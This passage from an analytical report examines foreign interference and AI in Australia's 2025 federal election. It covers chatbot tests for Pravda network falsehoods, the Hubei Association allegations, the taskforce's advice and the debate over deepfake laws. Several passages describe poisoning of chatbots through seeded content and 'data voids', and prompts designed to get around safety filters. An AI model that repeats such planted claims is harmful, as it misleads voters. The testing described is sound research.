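In mid-March, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots for the ABC on ten false claims then spreading online, such as one that a new Australian Muslim Party would contest the election. It put each claim to every chatbot as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from somebody trying to produce misinformation. Of the 300 answers, 50 contained false information, 233 debunked the claim and 17 gave no information. NewsGuard reported the 50 as a failure rate of 16.6 per cent.

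The rate is better evidence of how reliable the chatbots were than of the effect of Pravda Australia, which had only just increased its output. The chatbots also did worst when users asked for misinformation, and a person who does that is not being misled. The ABC ran a smaller test near the end of the campaign, after Pravda Australia had published thousands more stories. It found no significant rise in false answers, though two chatbots suggested that the Australian Muslim Party existed.

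NewsGuard had reported a much higher figure for the network's claims worldwide. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found that ten leading chatbots repeated them 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate on 22 April, during the Australian campaign. From Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots, repeating each several times, and collected 416 answers. Only 21, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support disinformation.

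Some of the gap comes from the methods. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, did not publish them all, and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own study was small, and one of the four chatbots tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, supported the false claim in 13.5 per cent of its answers. Alena Radina, also writing for UTS (2025), tried some of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot and got no Pravda links, though she calls her test anecdotal.

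Almost all the Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues found came from very specific prompts on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. They attribute the citations to "data voids", topics with little reliable information, rather than to successful manipulation. But both explanations could be true, because a propagandist could look for a void and fill it, and the researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. Elections also produce many voids naturally. There may be thousands of reliable articles about a prime minister and almost none about an independent candidate in a country seat, so a false story about the independent would have little competition.

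There is no sign that this happened in 2025. In January 2026, Devon Whittle, a director of the advocacy group Global Shield Australia, told a parliamentary inquiry that Russia had seeded the internet with Australian content to influence AI models, but that this didn't seem to have had a direct effect in Australia (AAP, *Poisoned chatbots, foreign actors could taint election*). He was still worried about later elections, and cited a study in which 250 documents were enough to influence a model. The study suggests that an operation need not be large, though getting a model to tell ordinary voters a particular lie is much harder than influencing it in some way. The chatbots in these tests have since been replaced, so the results are a better guide to 2025 than to the next election.

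### The Hubei Association

The allegation that received the most attention in the last week of the campaign did not involve AI. On 28 April *The Age* and *The Sydney Morning Herald* published a video of two volunteers for Monique Ryan, the independent member for Kooyong in Melbourne. One said, in Mandarin, that Ji Jianmin, president of the Hubei Association, "required us Chinese diaspora to support her". The association represents people from the Chinese province of Hubei. Sakkal (2025) reported in *Election watchdog opens probe into video of Ryan volunteers* that researchers had linked it to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party agency that builds influence at home and abroad.

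The AEC referred the video to the taskforce. Ryan said Ji had told people at a dinner that he supported her. She said she had never asked for his support and nobody had been compelled to volunteer, and she questioned whether people were interpreting the video correctly. Wanning Sun reported in Crikey (2025) that Ji said he was an Australian citizen, had no direct contact with official Chinese organisations, and had received no money or instructions from the party.

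A second referral followed within days. Capital Brief reported in *AEC to refer Labor's Clare O'Neil to integrity taskforce over China links* that about ten people linked to the association were to staff polling booths for O'Neil, a Labor minister, until a Labor member who had been recruiting them cancelled the request. O'Neil denied wrongdoing.

An Australian community leader may urge people, even forcefully, to vote for a candidate. The allegation of foreign interference lacked evidence that somebody in China had asked Ji to do so, and his association's past links with a party agency do not show that anyone did.

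In a statement current as at 22 May, the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce (2025) said it had "no information to indicate" that the reported activities were foreign interference. It did not name the association, but the description matches these reports. Although the statement does not clear anyone, the taskforce includes ASIO and the federal police, which had much better means of finding a connection to Beijing than the newspapers did.

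By then the accusation had done some damage. Liberal senator Jane Hume had said on breakfast television that O'Neil's volunteers "might be Chinese spies", and clips of the remark spread on WeChat within hours. Sun describes disbelief and resignation among Chinese-Australians, including one commentator who wanted to be left alone. Burgess had warned that foreign regimes frighten diaspora communities out of politics. An unsupported accusation of spying could have a similar effect, since the easiest way to avoid one is to stay out of politics.

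### The taskforce's final advice

The board gave its formal advice on 1 July, after the last results were official. It said the agencies "did not identify" any interference, foreign or otherwise, that "compromised the delivery" of the election and "would undermine the confidence" of Australians in its results. AAP later reported that no foreign interference had been identified, a broader claim than the board made.

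The advice covers only interference that the agencies detected and that was serious enough to compromise the delivery of the election. Delivery most naturally means the running of the election, such as the voting and the count. If a foreign service had used false stories to change a few dozen votes in Bradfield, the Sydney seat where the winner finished with 50.01 per cent, it could have changed who won without disrupting the voting or the count. If a foreign regime had frightened a family out of attending a rally, that would be foreign interference under Australia's definition, but the election would still have gone ahead as normal.

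This wording looks standard, since the board used the same formula a year later in the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *EIAT Board advice to the Electoral Commissioner on the 2026 Farrer by-election* (2026). There is no evidence that the board chose it to hide something. The advice is good evidence that the agencies found no serious disruption, but it is also consistent with failed attempts, and Pravda Australia may have been one. Taskforce agencies knew about the site before polling day but could still issue this advice, because the site had almost no readers and so had not compromised anything.

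The taskforce's assessment of AI was similarly limited. According to the AEC's election report, the taskforce judged that AI did not interfere with the delivery of the election and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results. This judgement does not cover whether AI changed anyone's vote. The reasoning behind it may never become public, since the taskforce's review of lessons from each election is classified.

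The federal police also told the inquiry that they had opened 15 investigations into possible electoral integrity offences. Four led to charges, mostly over threatening behaviour.

ASIO does not appear to have published its own account of the election. Burgess spoke about pro-Russian influencers six months later, but the activity he described concerned protests and marches. He has not said publicly what the specialist teams found or whether they had to act.

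## The responses Burgess and the taskforce favoured

Burgess said most about AI in his speeches of April 2024 and February 2025. They contain several responses to other threats, mainly spying, pressure on diaspora communities and the radicalisation of teenagers, but no plan against AI disinformation. Most of these responses could also apply to disinformation, but only one was a response to AI in particular.

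### Using AI against hostile AI

Burgess told the Press Club in 2024 that the "most obvious and possibly best defence" against hostile AI is AI itself. ASIO had already been using it for several years. He compared finding critical intelligence to looking for a needle in "a field of haystacks", and said AI could find worrying patterns in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months.

He did not explain how this would work against disinformation. One likely use is to find accounts that post similar wording within minutes of each other, or that were created in the same week from the same place, even if no single post looks suspicious. An analyst would then try to find out who runs the accounts.

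The analyst is essential because even a very accurate program makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose a program examines a million accounts, of which a foreign service runs 1,000, and classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It will catch 990 of the foreign accounts but also flag 9,990 others, so more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts will be false alarms.

Burgess said that ASIO's use of AI is subject to "strict ethical controls", which he did not describe, and that people always lead its decisions. That should prevent some of these mistakes, but it also limits how fast ASIO can work, and a foreign service can create new accounts faster than analysts can assess the old ones.

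Detecting AI-written text does not show that a foreign power is behind it, since Australian parties use the same tools. Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the federal police, expects AI to blur the lines between state-sponsored activity, crime and broader attempts at influence, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* (2026). Human sources may be more useful, because somebody inside a propaganda outfit can tell ASIO who pays for it. Burgess said in 2025 that human sources remain as critical to ASIO as they were in the Cold War.

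### Prosecution and publicity

Burgess promised to act against meddling in the 2025 election, then turned to AUKUS. He warned foreign services that Australia had "strong laws against espionage and foreign interference" and that ASIO worked closely with the federal police. He said the response might also include publicity, "something I know you hate".

Prosecution works best when an operation depends on people in Australia. If the puppeteer's employee in the 2022 plot was in the country, police could have tried to build a case. An operator overseas who uses AI to run fake Australian accounts may need no local helper, and the threat of a criminal charge does little to deter someone who never intends to visit. Burgess acknowledged this limit when he described two plots to harm people in Australia and said the planners were "beyond the reach of Australian law". Existing laws are a weaker deterrent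 to the extent that AI replaces local helpers.

Publicity can still damage an operation run from overseas, because once ASIO names a fake network, platforms can remove it and voters can discount what it published. But publicity also draws attention to an operation that few people may have noticed. The ABC's report about Pravda Australia probably reached far more people than the site did.

Burgess said that Australia's laws and operations had made the country a significantly harder target, and that some countries had "all but given up" harassing their diaspora communities there. If he is right, enforcement deters some foreign services. However, he did not name the countries, and harassing people in Australia usually requires local contacts, unlike posting online.

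### "I am not asking for new laws"

In the 2024 speech, Burgess said he was not asking for new laws, new powers or more resources. He was talking about end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The remark does not show that he preferred existing law to new rules on deepfakes.

A warrant lets ASIO intercept encrypted messages, but ASIO cannot read them unless the company behind the app helps. Burgess said this problem affected virtually all of ASIO's priority counter-terrorism and counter-espionage cases. He wanted technology companies to help ASIO carry out warrants under existing laws. His remarks were about encryption, not disinformation, so they do not show his views on how to regulate disinformation.

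Encryption matters indirectly to disinformation. A foreign intelligence officer may well send instructions to an influencer through an encrypted app, and those instructions would make the influencer's posts foreign interference.

### Help from the public and from other institutions

In 2025, Burgess urged people to ring the National Security Hotline if a foreign government was pressing them to leave Australia. He said Australians who saw this happening to one man had reported it, which helped the government's Counter Foreign Interference Taskforce.

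Reports from the public are likely to be less useful against disinformation. A neighbour may notice strangers asking where a man lives, but people who see a Facebook post can rarely tell who is behind it. People may also report ordinary political activity, as may have happened in the Hubei Association affair.

Burgess's broadest proposal was for "whole of society" responses to problems including the spread of misinformation and conspiracy theories, social media, mental health, encryption, grievance and the radicalisation of minors. Intelligence agencies would have to work with education, health and social services and with big technology companies. "You cannot regulate your way to fewer grievances," he said, but most of this part of his remarks concerned young extremists, and he was not arguing against rules on deepfakes.

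Technology companies are probably the most useful of these partners against disinformation because they can see which accounts share a device or an internet address, but they may not want to help. Tom Rogers, then the Electoral Commissioner, told a Senate inquiry in 2024 that companies such as X were less willing to remove disinformation than at the 2022 election, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads*. Schools can teach people to check what they read, but that takes years and cannot counter a last-minute fake video.

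### Advice for voters and candidates

The AEC's main contribution was its "Stop and Consider" campaign, which it expanded for the 2025 election. Advertisements sent voters to a page on the AEC website with tips on spotting false or misleading claims about the electoral process. The Australian Government (2026) described it in its reply to the Senate inquiry but gave no measure of the campaign's effect.

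The advice is most useful when voters have somewhere to check a claim. Somebody who reads that a polling place has closed can look it up on the AEC's website. Voters have no similar way to check a leaked recording of a candidate, and the persuasion experiments suggest that people often cannot tell when an AI is making false claims.

General warnings about fakes can also do harm if they make people doubt everything. In evidence included in the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the ABC warned of a "liars dividend", in which wrongdoers dismiss true accusations as fake news. A politician caught on a genuine recording would benefit if voters had learned to assume recordings are fake.

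The Australian Electoral Commission said the taskforce's guide for candidates brought together government advice on staying safe, meeting legal obligations and reporting threats. Such a guide could prompt a candidate to question an unusually generous stranger, but it would have been less help to the unwitting candidates in the 2022 plot.

### The laws that others wanted

The AEC acknowledged that it could do little beyond education. Rogers told the Senate inquiry that it "does not possess the legislative tools or internal technical capability" to deter, detect or adequately deal with AI-generated falsehoods about the voting process, such as where to vote or how to fill in a ballot paper.

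The two most relevant provisions of the Electoral Act require electoral material to carry an authorisation identifying who is responsible for it, and make it an offence during an election period to publish material likely to mislead voters about casting their vote. A party could therefore lawfully publish a deepfake of an opponent confessing to something, provided that it authorised the video properly and the video was not likely to mislead voters about how to cast their vote.

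Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024) lists the five recommendations that the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence made that October:

- Before the 2025 election, the government should introduce voluntary codes for watermarking AI-generated content and for attaching a record of its origin.
- It should review stronger measures, including mandatory codes for AI developers and platforms and a ban on political deepfakes during election periods, in time to legislate before the following election.
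- Any new restrictions should fit with the government's other planned rules on AI, misinformation and political advertising.
- The mandatory safeguards then planned for high-risk AI should also cover AI used in elections.
- The government should look at ways to improve people's understanding of AI, including that of parliamentarians.

SBS's *Why you could see deepfake ads* reported that four of the committee's six senators objected to some part of this. In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge complained that the report described the dangers but "fails to propose any urgent remedies". He wanted a temporary ban on "unauthorised" deepfake videos of candidates from the issue of the writs until the day after the vote, about five weeks in 2025. The ban would have exempted parody, satire, fair criticism and news reporting. By "unauthorised" he presumably meant made without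 the candidate's agreement, since he also complained that a deepfake was legal if somebody authorised it under the Electoral Act. David Pocock, an independent, also wanted a law before the 2025 election.

The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, objected for the opposite reason. In *Dissenting report*, they said they would welcome a review but not a rushed law that restricted speech. They opposed any rules on truth in political advertising because they thought separating truth from opinion was inherently subjective and should be left to the public.

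Rogers took a position between these two. He favoured mandatory watermarks on AI-generated election material and suggested a voluntary code of conduct for candidates. He said a complete ban on AI would be impractical and would prohibit useful work such as translating campaign messages.

The government introduced a bill in late 2024 to prohibit inaccurate and misleading electoral communications and to require a notice on digitally altered material. Parliament did not pass it before the May 2025 election, so Australians voted without a federal law aimed at election deepfakes. A separate misinformation bill would have let the media regulator enforce standards for how platforms handle false content. The government abandoned that bill in November 2024 because it lacked the votes in the Senate. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* noted that the government had not acted on the committee's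 call for a review either.

Burgess took no position in either speech, for himself or for ASIO, on labelling, a ban on deepfakes or truth-in-advertising rules. He may have wanted to keep ASIO out of an argument between the political parties. Most of the measures would also have applied mainly to Australian campaigners, and policing them is not ASIO's role.

### Free speech and the limits of regulation

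The Coalition senators' objection is strong when a claim mixes fact with prediction. Labor's AI-generated cat video, for example, suggested that Medicare was "at risk" under Peter Dutton, and whether that was true depends partly on what a voter thinks he would have done. The objection is much weaker for a fabricated recording of Dutton, because whether he said the words is a question of fact. A rule against fake recordings of candidates would restrict less speech than a general rule against misleading advertisements.

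Somebody would still have to enforce a ban on deepfakes during a campaign. Jeff Pope, the current Electoral Commissioner, told a parliamentary inquiry on 14 October 2026 that the more the AEC had to make such judgements, the greater the risk of a challenge to its impartiality. The Queenslander's *'Biting heads off puppies'* (2026) reported that he suggested a legal requirement to label deepfakes but warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication. The High Court has found this freedom in the Constitution, and the freedom limits the laws that parliaments can make. A short ban with exemptions for satire would probably be easier to defend than a complete one. Having a court or a separate body enforce the ban would also protect the AEC, which needs the losing side to trust its count.

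South Korea banned campaign videos that use AI-generated deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, and its election commission reportedly detected 388 violations before the April 2024 vote. The law did not stop people from making such material, but it gave the authorities a rule to enforce.

South Australia has had a truth-in-political-advertising law since 1985, and the Australian Capital Territory has had one since 2021. For the territory's 2024 election, the Canberra Liberals still released an AI-generated advertisement with a deepfake of the Labor Chief Minister, according to The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026). The territory's law covers misleading statements of fact, whether or not AI produced them, so a deepfake does not automatically break it.

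None of these laws would have much effect on a foreign intelligence service, which already hides its identity and is unlikely to label its own fakes. Labels might even help it a little if voters came to assume unlabelled videos were real. Rules for platforms are more promising because a platform can find and remove a network whose operators are beyond the law's reach. The abandoned misinformation bill came closest to that approach, but it also drew the strongest objections, because standards meant for foreign propaganda can affect what Australians say to one another.

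There is a stronger case for using education and exposure against foreign disinformation than for legislation, because they do not depend on the culprit obeying Australian law and they restrict nobody's speech. There is little evidence of how well they work. A narrow law would be more useful against deepfakes by Australian parties, which can be identified, located and fined.

### Late 2026

In April 2026 the government said it would consider changing electoral law after the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters had finished its inquiry into the 2025 election. The committee's interim report in June made 14 recommendations, mainly in response to aggressive behaviour at polling places. They included a code of conduct for campaigners and tougher authorisation rules, so that voters can see who pays for advertisements, according to The Southern Wire's *Electoral committee warns of 'assault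 on democracy'* (2026). The committee left generative AI for a final report due in November. That report appears to have had no news coverage by 5 December, so the committee may have missed its deadline, and its recommendations on AI are not known.

Pope gave his evidence to a different committee, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Members asked him about a deepfake of the prime minister handing cash to "someone dodgy" and another of him biting the head off a puppy. Pope said the AEC had no power to contain either, but it could act against a deepfake that told people to number only two boxes on their ballot paper, because that would mislead them about casting a vote. The AEC's powers were much as Rogers had described them two years earlier, although Pope now said AI "amplifies and accelerates existing threats".

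That committee published its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported a national approach to AI literacy and more control for people over AI-generated uses of their image and voice, judging by the industry reactions in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. Candidates with a legal right over their likeness might be able to object to a deepfake without asking the AEC to rule on its political content, but a court case could easily outlast the campaign.

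State politicians had meanwhile begun using AI in their campaigns. Before Victoria's 2026 election, the Liberals ran deepfake advertisements based on rumours that the Labor premier napped during the workday, and Labor ran one showing the Liberal and One Nation leaders threatening to "Americanise" health care. The Point reported these cases as the New South Wales parliament prepared to debate a truth-in-advertising law on 12 November. More than 31,000 people had signed a petition for the law, and The Point's publisher, the Australia Institute, supports such laws.

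On 24 November Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the Senate that AI was making foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise". Burgess had made a similar forecast in 2024, but Wong described it as already happening. Information Age's report of her speech gives no example. It also says that Burgess and Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke had raised concerns that foreign states could use data centres in Australia for interference, which is a different problem from disinformation.

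The government plans to create an AI safety regulator in 2027, update criminal laws and legislate mandatory safety and security protections. Those protections would have little effect on a foreign service that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.
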